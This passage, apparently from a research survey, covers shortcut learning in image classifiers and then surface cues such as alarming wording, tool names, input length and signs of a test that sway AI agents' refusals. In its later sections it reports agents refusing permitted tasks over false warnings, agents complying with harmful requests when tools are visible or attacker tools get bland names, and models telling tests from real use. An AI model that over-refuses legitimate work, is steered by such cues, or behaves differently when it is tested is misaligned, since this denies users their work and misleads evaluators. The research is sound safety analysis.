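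Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. Across four benchmarks, it closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. But these scores depend on using group labels in the validation set to choose the method's settings. When Liu and colleagues used average validation accuracy instead, the scores dropped to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. A small labeled set can be enough. With 119 Waterbirds validation images, a tenth of the usual number, the method still reached 86.9%, though it fell to 76.0% with half as many.

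Idrissi and colleagues found a much smaller advantage for Just Train Twice when they tuned every method equally. It averaged 74.1% over the four benchmarks, compared with 73.5% for ERM and 76.2% for a version of ERM that draws from each class equally often. The class-balanced version also took about half as long per pass as Just Train Twice. Class balancing still leaves bird and background matching 95% of the time, so its success suggests that much of the benefit on these benchmarks comes from correcting the imbalance between classes.

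### How wrong labels break the method

A network may misclassify a training picture because the picture is an exception or because its label is wrong, and Just Train Twice copies both kinds. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of wrong labels by flipping a random share of the labels in Waterbirds. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with the paper's own method in the last column.

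| Flipped labels | ERM | Just Train Twice | Selection by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 84.6% | 82.8% |
| 10% | 64.8% | 56.5% | 84.2% |
| 20% | 64.9% | 6.0% | 83.2% |
| 30% | 62.9% | 2.7% | 81.8% |

The fall is so steep because wrong labels come to outnumber correct ones in the second training set. If the first network simply follows the background, then at 10% noise its error set contains about 456 majority pictures with wrong labels and 216 minority pictures with correct ones. The network appears to get the other 24 minority pictures right, because their wrong labels match the background. With λ = 50, about 60% of the labels in the second training set are wrong. At 20% noise, about 77% are wrong.

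In a task with two classes, a wrong label is the opposite answer, so a network trained mostly on wrong labels will learn to give the opposite answer. The average accuracy fits this explanation. It fell from 67.0% at 10% label noise to 13.5% at 20%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

Oh and colleagues instead selected pictures on which the first network was uncertain, whatever their labels. This works only if the network doesn't memorize wrong labels or become overconfident, so they trained it with a noise-resistant loss and a penalty on overconfident answers.

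*Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) explains why a noise-resistant loss is not enough for methods that select examples by error. If a network resists wrong labels, its predictions continue to differ from them, so the mislabeled examples end up in the error set. The proposed method first cleans the labels by giving each example the majority label of its nearest neighbors among the network's features. If 20% of labels are wrong and an example has 15 neighbors that truly belong to its class, the vote fails only about 0.4% of the time. The vote is most likely to fail for minority examples. If the features mix bird and background, a waterbird on land may have mostly landbirds as neighbors, and the vote would replace its correct label with a wrong one.

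A small set of reliable labels can also help. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses a group-labeled set to choose weights for the remaining training examples. It reports that worst-group accuracy fell only slightly with up to 40% of the other labels corrupted, because the mislabeled minority examples received weights close to zero.

### Automatic feature reweighting

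The first network in Just Train Twice has to stop early because it can eventually memorize the exceptions. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, avoid this by looking for mistakes on pictures the network has not seen. They train a network fully on 80% of the training set, then retrain its last layer on the other 20%. Each example in that 20% gets a weight proportional to

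β × e^(−γp),

where p is the probability that the network gives the correct label, γ is a tunable setting, and β is larger for rarer classes. At γ = 4.4, a picture with p = 0.10 counts about 42 times as much as one from the same class with p = 0.95. On Waterbirds, this setting gave each of the four groups between 15% and 31% of the total weight.

Training took only about 6% longer than ERM on average across the benchmarks. Worst-group accuracy was 90.4% on Waterbirds and 82.0% on CelebA. On CelebA, the network also does poorly on blond women, who get much more of the extra weight than blond men because there are many more of them. The researchers trained another network to find the most balanced weights possible from predictions and class labels, but it could not balance the groups either.

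Like Just Train Twice, the method used group labels to choose its settings, although five labeled pictures were nearly enough on Waterbirds. Roder and Schweighofer, who selected models without group labels, measured 78.6% on the same benchmark. The formula also gives extra weight to wrong labels, because a good network assigns them a low probability.

### SubpopBench

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training over 10,000 models. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, then trained a model with the best combination three times. The paper also introduced SubpopBench, the library that Bell and colleagues later used to study benchmarks.

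In the hardest condition, neither the training set nor the validation set had group labels, so methods that require groups treated each class as a group. The table shows worst-group accuracy for some of the methods in this condition.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Average over 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 57.6% | 59.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.2% | 48.3% | 60.1% |
| Class-balanced sampling | 70.0% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
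| Group DRO, with classes as groups | 73.1% | 68.3% | 64.5% |
| ERM, then a class-balanced last layer (CRT) | 76.3% | 69.6% | 66.1% |
| DFR, with classes as groups | 89.0% | 73.7% | 66.2% |

Just Train Twice had almost no advantage over ERM on average, while methods that trained the last layer separately did well. DFR's 89.0% on Waterbirds may not carry over to other data, because DFR normally retrains on the validation set, and in the Waterbirds validation set each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds. Balancing the classes would therefore also balance the groups, without group labels.

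The benefits also depended on what was wrong with the data. Rebalancing the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 8.1 points on datasets with mainly spurious correlations and 11.9 points on those with mainly classes of unequal size. It lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on datasets where the test set contained attribute values absent from the training data.

### Choosing a model without group labels

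Even without group labels, a developer can calculate accuracy for each class and choose the model with the highest *worst-class accuracy*. Yang and colleagues compared this rule with an ideal one that always picks the model with the highest worst-group accuracy. Across six datasets, worst-group accuracy was an average of 1.8 points below the ideal when models were chosen by worst-class accuracy, and 15.0 points below when they were chosen by overall accuracy.

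Worst-class accuracy can substitute for worst-group accuracy when the worst group belongs to a class that the model also handles badly overall. But it can miss a shortcut completely if the classes are balanced. In the cow-and-camel example, the background rule has 95% accuracy in each class and the shape rule has 90%, so selecting by worst-class accuracy would choose the background rule, even though its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

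Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, estimate the missing attribute instead. They train a simple linear classifier to predict the class from the features of a network pretrained by *self-supervised learning*, which uses pictures without labels. Such a classifier tends to follow the shortcut, so its prediction serves as a guess at the attribute. If a picture is labeled "waterbird" but the classifier predicts "landbird", it probably shows a waterbird on land. They choose among models by their accuracy on each combination of true label and guess.

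Tsirigotis and colleagues also use the guesses to train the final network. If 95% of the pictures with the guess "waterbird" are waterbirds, then for every picture with that guess, training adds log 0.95 ≈ −0.05 to the network's score for "waterbird" and log 0.05 ≈ −3.0 to its score for "landbird". These additions already account for the shortcut, so training pushes the network less toward learning it and more toward learning whatever identifies the exceptions. The network classifies new pictures using its scores without the additions. Worst-group accuracy was 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA, with no group labels in training or model selection. On Waterbirds, they used a network pretrained on ImageNet instead of a self-supervised one.

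### Why reweighting cannot replace missing groups

These methods all need exceptions in the data. Suppose Waterbirds contained only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. A rule based on the bird and a rule based on the background would then both classify every training picture correctly. Giving some pictures more weight could not make training favor the bird, because neither rule makes any mistakes. The result would depend on which feature the network learns more easily.

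The usual formula for correcting group sizes also fails when a group has no training examples. It weights each example by its group's share of the test set divided by the group's share of the training set. If waterbirds on land make up a quarter of a balanced test set and none of the training set, their weight would be 0.25/0, which is undefined. Group DRO cannot calculate a loss for an empty group. Just Train Twice cannot find exceptions that are absent from the training set, so its error set could contain only pictures that are mislabeled or difficult for other reasons.

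Tsirigotis and colleagues tested this with photographs of a robot arm holding a colored object. The task was to recognize the object's shape. Every shape and every color appeared in training, but each shape appeared in only some of the six colors. The test gave all combinations equal weight.

| Colors per shape in training | Share of combinations seen | ERM | Group DRO | Just Train Twice | Tsirigotis and colleagues |
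|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 31.9% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 59.6% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 47.7% | 46.0% | 48.9% | 80.5% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 71.9% | 69.7% | 67.8% | 91.1% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 83.1% | 82.2% | 83.3% | 98.1% |

ERM, group DRO and Just Train Twice scored about as well as a network that recognized every familiar combination and failed on every new one. Tsirigotis and colleagues' method did much better, but they attribute the gain to self-supervised pretraining, not to the adjusted scores. Pretraining had given the network features that better separated shape from color, a source of information that reweighting lacks.

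### Making the missing combinations

Another option is to create the missing pictures. Roder and Schweighofer's *AutoBackSwap* does this in four steps:

1. **Find the foreground.** A person divides a few hundred training pictures into 16 × 16 grids and marks the squares that contain the object. For Waterbirds, one annotator marked 287 pictures in a little over four hours. A small network learns from these examples to find the object in the rest of the training set.
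2. **Separate the object from the background.** The method uses a strict outline to cut out the object, so that little of the old background comes with it. It uses a more generous outline to remove the object from the background, so that no part of the object stays behind.
3. **Fill in the background.** An image-generation network fills the hole.
4. **Recombine at random.** During training, the method draws an object, slightly rotates, resizes or moves it, and pastes it onto a randomly drawn background. The picture keeps the object's label.

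The method doesn't need background labels. For each new picture, it picks a class at random and takes the background from a picture in that class. If every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land, each bird gets each kind of background about half the time, so the background no longer predicts the label.

Roder and Schweighofer trained each method on the full Waterbirds training set and again after removing the 240 minority pictures. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

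| Method | With minority groups | Without minority groups |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Automatic feature reweighting | 78.6% | 22.2% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| An older editing method that uses exact outlines of the birds | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | more than 92.7% | 92.2% |

Removing 5% of the training pictures lowered ERM's score by 41.5 points and last-layer retraining's by 75.6 points, which moved last-layer retraining from the second-highest score to the lowest. The two methods that edit pictures lost far less. General-purpose image changes were less effective than targeted editing. ERM trained with blended pictures, pasted patches and altered colors scored only 15.9% without the minority groups.

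AutoBackSwap may score high on Waterbirds partly because the test pictures are also birds pasted onto backgrounds, like the pictures the method creates for training. Real photographs of waterbirds on land could differ more from the training pictures. On the six versions of Spawrious, whose pictures come from an image generator, the method's worst-group accuracy ranged from 64.3% to 92.6%. It beat ERM on five, in one case by 38 points, and roughly matched it on the sixth (88.9% against 89.1%). On the hardest many-to-many version, the older editing method scored slightly higher than AutoBackSwap.

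### What background swapping assumes

Swapping works only if the developer knows which part of the image contains the shortcut. AutoBackSwap can weaken a link between birds and water without anyone identifying water as the cue, but someone must first decide that the bird matters and the background doesn't. It would not correct for a misleading texture on the bird itself, and changing the background of a CelebA photograph would not remove the link between gender and hair color.

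The method must also separate the cue from the object. In an experiment with deliberately inaccurate outlines, marking too much of the picture as bird did little harm, but marking too little sharply reduced worst-group accuracy. Outlines that are too small leave pieces of the old bird in the background, where they can conflict with the new label. The quality of the filling mattered less, since using the picture's average color instead of a generated background lowered accuracy by only a few points.

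Finally, the label must stay correct after the edit. A gull moved to a forest background is still a waterbird, but if the task were to classify habitats, the same edit would make the label wrong. In medical images, a cue such as a chest drain may overlap the area a doctor needs to examine, and removing it could erase signs of disease. A developer should have someone who knows the task inspect a sample of the edited pictures before training on them.

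Edited pictures can also test a classifier, but a classifier trained on them may have learned to handle the marks of editing. If the original data contains no exceptions, the developer still needs to collect real ones for the final test.

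## Surface features of agent safety scenarios that could trigger refusal

To look for shortcuts in AI agents as researchers do in image classifiers, developers must first decide which facts determine whether a task is permitted and which only correlate with the answer.

### From pictures to tasks

As before, the label is "refuse" or "proceed". The core features are authorization (whether someone entitled to approve the action has done so) and consequences. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete customer records. The agent should proceed if the database's owner approved the deletion and the records are spare copies, and refuse if nobody approved it and no other copy exists. Neither the word "urgent" in the request nor the length of the log file affects authorization or consequences, so each could serve as an attribute, like the land or water background in Waterbirds.

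A cue can cause errors in two directions, and each has its own measure:

effect on permitted tasks = refusal rate with the cue − refusal rate without it

effect on forbidden tasks = refusal rate with the cue − refusal rate without it.

If an agent uses only a task's core features to decide whether to refuse, adding or removing a surface cue doesn't change its refusal rate. If adding the cue to harmless tasks raises the rate, the cue causes over-refusal. If removing the cue from harmful tasks lowers the rate, the agent carries out some harmful tasks that it would have refused with the cue present.

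The comparison with images is imperfect for two reasons. A photograph of a bird shows the bird, but the approval for an agent's action may be in a record that the agent has to look up. A warning may also be a true statement about an action's consequences, so it can be relevant to whether the agent should refuse, whereas the water behind a bird is not part of the bird's anatomy.

The table lists some candidate cues. The second, third and fourth columns are conjectures. In the last column, evidence is direct if researchers changed the cue in tasks with tools and measured whether the model refused or acted. It is indirect if they measured something related, such as refusals in chat, or changed the request's meaning along with the cue. "Absent" means the studies discussed here provide no evidence, though others may, since research on agents is growing quickly.

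| Candidate cue | How it could come to predict the label | Error on permitted tasks | Error on forbidden tasks | Evidence that behavior depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming wording | Writers mark dangers with words like "prohibited" | Stops at a false warning | Misses a risk described calmly | Direct |
| Threatening tool name | Writers invent a special tool for the harmful action | Refuses an approved security test | Uses a harmful tool with a bland name | Direct for forbidden tasks, weak for permitted ones |
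| Length | Forbidden tasks need more text to set up | Refuses long, ordinary jobs | Carries out short harmful requests | Direct, but confounded |
| Position of the harmful step | The harm always comes last | Balks at harmless final steps | Misses harm in an early step | Absent |
| Domain | Forbidden tasks involve hacking, permitted ones office work | Refuses a security researcher | Makes an unauthorized payroll change | Indirect |
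| Policy text | Only forbidden tasks quote a policy | Refuses what the policy allows | Proceeds when no rule is written down | Direct, but the text was relevant |
| Visible tools | Refusal training mostly uses chat without tools | Refuses more readily in chat | Proceeds because tools are present | Direct for forbidden tasks |
| Signs of a test | Simulated tasks usually call for refusal | Refuses harmless simulations | Proceeds in real use | Indirect |

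Direct evidence of this kind shows only that the agent's behavior depends on the cue. To show that the agent *learned* a shortcut, researchers must also link this dependence to a correlation in the training data.

### A learned shortcut in tool choice

*Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made that connection for a different decision, which tool to use. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 math problems, which usually call for running code. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and is rewarded for correct ones. In each run, they added an irrelevant cue to one of the two kinds of question. They then added the same cue to new math problems and counted unnecessary searches.

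After training with a tag resembling a web-index entry on the factual questions, the model searched on 40.1% of school math problems that carried the tag and 0.9% of the same problems without it. Its accuracy was almost the same in both cases (83.0% and 84.4%), so a test of final answers would have missed the shortcut. The researchers also varied how closely another cue, an instruction about answer format, was tied to searching:

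| Training examples with the cue that called for search | Extra searches on harder math, in points | Extra searches on school math, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

Each row comes from a single training run of one small model, so the sharp drop between 80% and 70% may not appear in other runs or models. A set of scenarios in which 75% of alarming tasks are forbidden is therefore not necessarily safe.

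The cue's meaning also mattered. When the researchers attached code-like tags to the factual questions, searches on math problems rose by at most 3.5 points. Code-like tags on the math problems led to little unnecessary use of code on factual questions, apparently because training had barely improved the model's math. If refusal works the same way, the riskiest cues are those that suggest refusal, such as warnings and threatening names, in models that have already learned to refuse. This is an extrapolation, since these agents never had to refuse anything.

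### Alarming wording

The best-known evidence on wording comes from chat models of 2023. *XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones in vocabulary, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe contrasts made by slightly editing the safe prompts. With its original system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. Without the system prompt, the figures fell to 14% and 15.6%. GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4%, mostly questions about the private details of fictional characters.

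Röttger and colleagues attributed the refusals to "lexical overfitting", or oversensitivity to certain words. Their results are now history as a description of current models, but newer safety training can recreate the problem. In *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained three small reasoning models to refuse harmful requests, then measured how often they refused safe XSTest prompts:

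| Model | Before safety training | After training on example answers | After reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning with the researchers' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 0% | 56% | 70% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 0% | 43% | 34% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8% | 41% | 26% | 7% |

The method in the last column finds the words that most affect a refusal, puts them into harmless requests, and adds those requests to the training data. It also trains the model to answer consistently when the chat template, the fixed markers around a user's message, is hidden. Without the added requests, the 7B model's rate was still 65%, so these requests account for most of its improvement.

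Sensitive words are probably only part of the explanation. In a version with example answers, harmless requests built around the most influential words lowered the average refusal rate on three tests of over-refusal from 48.7% to 28.0%. Requests built around randomly picked words lowered it to 35.3%, about two thirds of the improvement. Some of the random picks will have been sensitive words too, but the result suggests that the original training also contained too few harmless requests.

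The chat template was itself a cue. In one test, after training on example answers, the 7B model blocked 99.0% of the harmful requests with the template and 77.7% without it. A scenario writer looking for suspicious words would miss this cue.

The closest experiments on agents are in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026). Xiao took permitted tasks from the AgentAbstain benchmark and added a false notice of an "urgent compliance hold" to a document or record that the agent would read. Xiao worded the notice as unverified and left the official records unchanged. The table gives the share of 51 tasks that the agent completed without the notice but not with it. "Cautious instructions" means an added system prompt that put caution first.

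| Model | Usual instructions | Cautious instructions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

The second column is weak evidence of a shortcut because the cautious instructions told the agent to stop if it found any warning or hold. The first column better measures the effect of the notice itself, although it includes some chance failures because each agent attempted each task only once.

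In one run with cautious instructions, the DeepSeek agent reported that the file's own record listed the file as approved, then followed the notice anyway. The agent had found the core feature but gave it too little weight. A warning in capital letters is also highly available because it appears in one place and needs no interpretation, while checking authorization may require comparing several records.

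A second experiment came closer to isolating the effect of wording. Xiao described the same legal hold on a document in two ways. One was a notice in capitals forbidding any use, and the other gave only facts, such as the case number and the date of a subpoena. To pass the benchmark, the agent had to stop in both cases.

| Model | Stopped at the warning, document tasks | Stopped at the facts, document tasks | Difference in publishing tasks |
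|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 0% | 0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 95% | 48% | +43 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 14% | −14 points |

There were only seven tasks of each kind, so at least six had to change in the same direction, and none in the other, for a difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. DeepSeek's result in the document tasks was the only one that met this threshold. The warning also contained an explicit order to stop, whereas an agent given the facts had to infer that it should. The difference may come more from the order than from the alarming vocabulary. Xiao would need to test a calm order to stop and an alarming description without an order to separate the two effects.

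### Tool names

In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) renamed tools without changing what they did. They started with Agent Security Bench, in which a planted instruction is meant to make the agent call an attacker's tool. Most of these tools have threatening names, such as "DNSPoisoning", which they changed to "DNSConfiguration". They counted an attack as successful only if the agent called the tool and never refused.

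With neutral names, the success rate rose from 36.7% to 48.3% for GPT-5-mini and from 20.9% to 34.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Small changes to the names' formatting had no clear effect, and neither did neutral wording in the tool descriptions alone.

The researchers made the opposite change in MCPTox, a benchmark that hides a harmful instruction in the description of a tool with a neutral name, such as "stone" or "fish". Replacing the neutral names with threatening ones reduced the attack success rate from 32.0% to 21.0% for GPT-5-mini and from 9.0% to 4.9% for Haiku. Both experiments seem to show that threatening words make agents more careful.

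However, the new MCPTox names were also longer, with more parts and different capitalization, so the researchers tested harmless names of the same form. For GPT-5-mini, these lowered the success rate by 8.5 points, which suggests that the form of the names, rather than their vocabulary, caused most of the original 11-point fall. For Haiku, the harmless names made almost no difference. Threatening names lowered its rate by a further 3.9 points, but this was no longer significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

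Evidence about permitted tasks is weaker. Karamchandani and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini in AgentDojo, where attackers try to misuse ordinary tools, after renaming a tool with threatening wording. Completion of legitimate tasks that needed the tool fell from 33.9% to 28.6%, but completion of other tasks rose by 5.2 percentage points, although nothing relevant to them had changed. The agent showed no sign of refusing to use the renamed tool, which it called in 99.6% of the runs that needed it, the same rate as before. The fall in completion may be unrelated to the name.

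#### When a name is real evidence

An agent normally can't inspect a tool's code, so the tool's name may be among the best evidence of what it does. Refusing to call a tool named "DNSPoisoning" can be a sound judgment about consequences. On this view, the renaming experiment removed information that the agent was right to use.

The researchers looked for neutral names that matched the threatening ones in form and found candidates for 30 of the 32 tools they had renamed. In a blind check, only 10 of these names still described the same function, so they dropped the experiment. The rise of 12 to 13 points in Agent Security Bench therefore reflects the loss of both an alarming word and information about the tool.

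Whether a tool's name is a shortcut depends partly on what other evidence the agent has. If the description states the harmful effect, the name adds little, and an agent that lets a bland name outweigh the description is relying on a shortcut. MCPTox is closer to this case because the harmful instruction stays in the description whatever the tool is called.

A tool's name can also indicate only the consequences of using it, not whether the user has permission. For example, a security team may have permission to poison DNS records on its own test network. An agent that refuses without checking for permission has ignored a core feature, even if it understood the tool perfectly.

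How informative a tool's name is also depends on who chose it. An attacker can easily rename a tool, so a bland name is poor evidence of safety when the tool comes from an unknown source. The usefulness of a chest drain as a cue in X-rays likewise depends on the setting.

Studies of tool choice give mixed evidence on how available names are as cues. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) tested how five current models chose among tools with the same function. Changes to the input fields affected their choices most strongly and consistently. For example, renaming an email tool's "to" field to "recipient_id" reduced its share of choices to between 1% and 10% when the alternative kept "to". Changing the tools' names had weaker and less consistent effects. *BiasBusters* (2025) also found that changing descriptions affected tool choice more reliably than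 changing names.

Models can sometimes choose tools without informative names. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), replacing 15 tool names with numbered labels lowered one small model's accuracy from 100% to 80%, while another stayed at 100%. None of these experiments involved refusal, and in Agent Security Bench the names mattered but the descriptions didn't. Whether a model can use a cue to choose a tool is therefore a poor guide to whether it can use that cue to refuse one. Developers who check for shortcuts should still look at input fields, which are easy to overlook.

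### Length and position

Every scenario has a length, which could be an unintended clue, like the number of white pixels in the pictures of stars and moons. In *BLINDSPOT*, for instance, conversations about forbidden tasks could easily run longer, because the simulated adversarial users rephrase a request after a refusal, while the legitimate users leave once their task is complete.

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested how refusals change as the input gets longer. They used the easiest version of AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks and harmless counterparts with simulated tools. This version gives detailed instructions and names the first tool to call. Before or after the task, they added between 1,000 and 200,000 *tokens*, the word fragments that language models process. This padding was random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia articles on the topic, or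 descriptions of other tasks.

With random padding after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens, while Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%. The paper's abstract gives Grok 4 Fast's rate at 200,000 tokens as about 10%, but the results section describes it as half the original rate, which would be about 40%.

Both models were also losing the ability to do the tasks. On harmless tasks, GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok's fell to zero. A model that can no longer follow its task may stop refusing because it doesn't recognize the harm, or may appear to refuse because it can't continue. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost only 10 points on harmless tasks, and its refusal rate fell slightly as the context grew to 50,000 tokens,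 then jumped near the model's length limit.

None of this establishes that the models learned length as a shortcut. The researchers did not examine whether forbidden tasks were longer or shorter in the models' training data. They suggest that training may have concentrated on short inputs, in which case 200,000 tokens would be unfamiliar even if length and forbidden tasks were uncorrelated in the data. If the models had learned the shortcut, length should also affect refusal at ordinary scenario lengths, where the models can still do the tasks, and the effect should match the direction of the correlation in training. It remains unclear how easily a model can detect differences in length within that range.

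Long inputs can also weaken the core feature. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that models working with images refused less when they used tools, partly because accumulating tool output made the harmful intent less prominent. Repeating the original request and image before the final answer restored some refusals. CLIP had similar trouble when objects were small.

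The position of the harmful step is a separate cue. If that step always comes last, an agent might learn to be suspicious only at the end. The nearest evidence is that GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast lost ability faster when the padding came after the task than when it came before. But that experiment compared task performance and moved the entire task, not a harmful step within it, so it doesn't measure how available a step's position is as a cue.

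### Domain

Topic words are likely to be highly available because they recur throughout a scenario, but the evidence that they drive refusal is indirect. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (*Before Retrieval Begins*, 2026) studied whether models would fetch a web page to help with a harmful request. They split each of 147 requests into three parts: a topic, such as a controlled substance; a requested operation, such as explaining how to produce it; and a phrase asking for detail, such as "step by step". They made eight versions of each request by keeping or neutralizing each part, then averaged each part's effect over all settings of the other two.

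Across seven open models, the operation changed the rate of tool calls by 19 percentage points, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the request for detail. The operation's effect ranged from −6 points in one model to 40 in another, but the three parts ranked in the same order by effect in three closed models.

For these requests, the models responded more to what the user wanted done than to the subject. But the 8 points for topic don't measure a shortcut, because changing the topic can also change whether the request is harmful. Explaining how to produce soap, for example, is harmless. A cleaner test would compare permitted tasks in sensitive and ordinary domains, such as an approved security audit and an approved invoice review.

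The verb "delete" or "transfer" could become a shortcut to refusal if most forbidden tasks used those verbs, even though authorized deletions and transfers are routine.

### Policy text and visible tools

A written policy is legitimate evidence when it applies to the task. But if writers include policies only in forbidden scenarios, the agent could use a shortcut and refuse whenever it sees a policy, without applying it. When policy text uses standard phrases, detecting it is much easier than applying it.

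In small open models, safety instructions have had limited effects. Nawal and colleagues tested a warning in the system prompt, a restriction in the tool's description, and both together. The rate of harmful tool calls fell by an average of 14.2 percentage points, but the models still made the call for 6% to 72% of harmful requests with both in place. In a similar test of four models, *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports that the two measures together lowered the average rate of harmful calls from 67.7% to 55.8%. In one of those models, the warning alone raised the rate from 67.2% to 82.4%.

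These results don't suggest a strong tendency to refuse whenever a policy is present. But a model could make fewer harmful calls because it applied the policy or because it had become less willing to do anything, so the effect on permitted tasks matters too. Xiao's cautious instructions provide some evidence of that effect. On permitted tasks without a false warning, they left Gemini's completion rate at 96% but lowered DeepSeek's from 98% to 90% and GPT-5.4's from 88% to 71%. For Gemini, the cautious policy caused problems only when combined with a warning, so testing each cue separately would have missed most of the effect.

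The presence of tools can have the opposite effect. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo et al., 2026) tested eight open models on the same harmful AgentHarm requests in increasingly agent-like settings. The table shows refusal rates for three of the models. The third column gives the results when the models could see the tools but were told to answer in words.

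| Model | Chat | Told it is an agent, no tools | Tools visible | Told to call the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

Describing the models as agents made little difference, but showing them the tools made all eight refuse less often. One possible reason is that refusal training consists mostly of chat, while training with tools consists mostly of tasks to complete, so models learn to treat a list of tools as a cue to proceed. Rodríguez and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their experiment compares settings within models that were already trained.

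They found that the models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones when tools were present, but the models needed a stronger signal of harm before they refused. This resembles image classifiers that detect a bird but base their label on the background. A weakened refusal signal may not fully explain the unsafe tool calls, however. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, restoring the signal reversed only a minority of them in four of the five models, mostly by removing the call instead of making it safe.

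### Signs that a scenario is a test

Simulated scenarios often contain invented company names, placeholder identity numbers or unusually tidy folders. If most simulated tasks in an agent's training call for refusal and most realistic ones don't, these details predict whether the agent should refuse. An agent that relied on them would refuse harmless simulations. More dangerously, it would look safer in tests than it is in real use.

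Models can pick up such signs. Needham and coauthors showed in 2025 that language models can tell evaluations from ordinary use, as Karamchandani and colleagues recount. In 2026, Deckenbach and coauthors found that models trained on documents about the design of safety evaluations did better on safety benchmarks. The second result is relevant to learned shortcuts because it links a change in training to a change in measured safety. It is indirect evidence about agents, since the models could also have scored better because they learned what safe behavior looks like.

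This cue is unusually hard to test. Researchers can rewrite a warning or rename a tool and keep everything else the same, but every scenario they build is still a test. They can make some scenarios more realistic than others and compare refusal rates, but they have almost no examples of the group they most need, harmful tasks in real use. The COVID-19 collections likewise had almost no examples in their minority groups.

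## Checking and rebalancing a set of agent safety scenarios

A developer can check a set of scenarios for these cues before training an agent on it, then test whether the trained agent depends on them. The table lists seven steps in order. A *generator* is the person, team or language model that writes the scenarios.

| Step | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the cues | What to check | Cues that nobody thought of |
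| 2. Cross-tabulate each cue with the label | Whether the cue predicts the label, and which groups are small or empty | Whether an agent uses the cue |
| 3. Train a simple predictor on the surface cues alone | How well the listed cues predict the label together | That the set has no other shortcuts |
| 4. Edit one cue at a time | Whether the edit changes what the agent does | Whether the agent learned this from the scenarios |
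| 5. Test the crossed groups | How the agent does when the cue and the label disagree | Which difference between the groups is responsible |
| 6. Rebalance the set and retrain | Whether breaking the correlation helps | Whether the agent now relies on another cue |
| 7. Retest on scenarios from a different generator | Whether the improvement survives a change of style and tools | Shortcuts that both generators share |

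### Counting cues and predicting labels

Suppose a set contains 1,000 scenarios that an agent should refuse and 1,000 that it should carry out. All the numbers in this example are invented. Counting the tool names gives the following groups:

| | Alarming tool name | Neutral tool name |
|---|---|---|
| Should refuse | 950 | 50 |
| Should proceed | 50 | 950 |

An agent that decided only by the names, refusing whenever they were alarming, would be right in 1,900 of the 2,000 scenarios, or 95%. On a set with four equal groups, it would be right 50% of the time.

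Real data can be even more lopsided. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, examined the training data of guard models, which check text or actions for harm. In one dataset, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labeled "unharmful". The dataset had no harmful responses that contained a refusal, so reweighting could not correct the imbalance.

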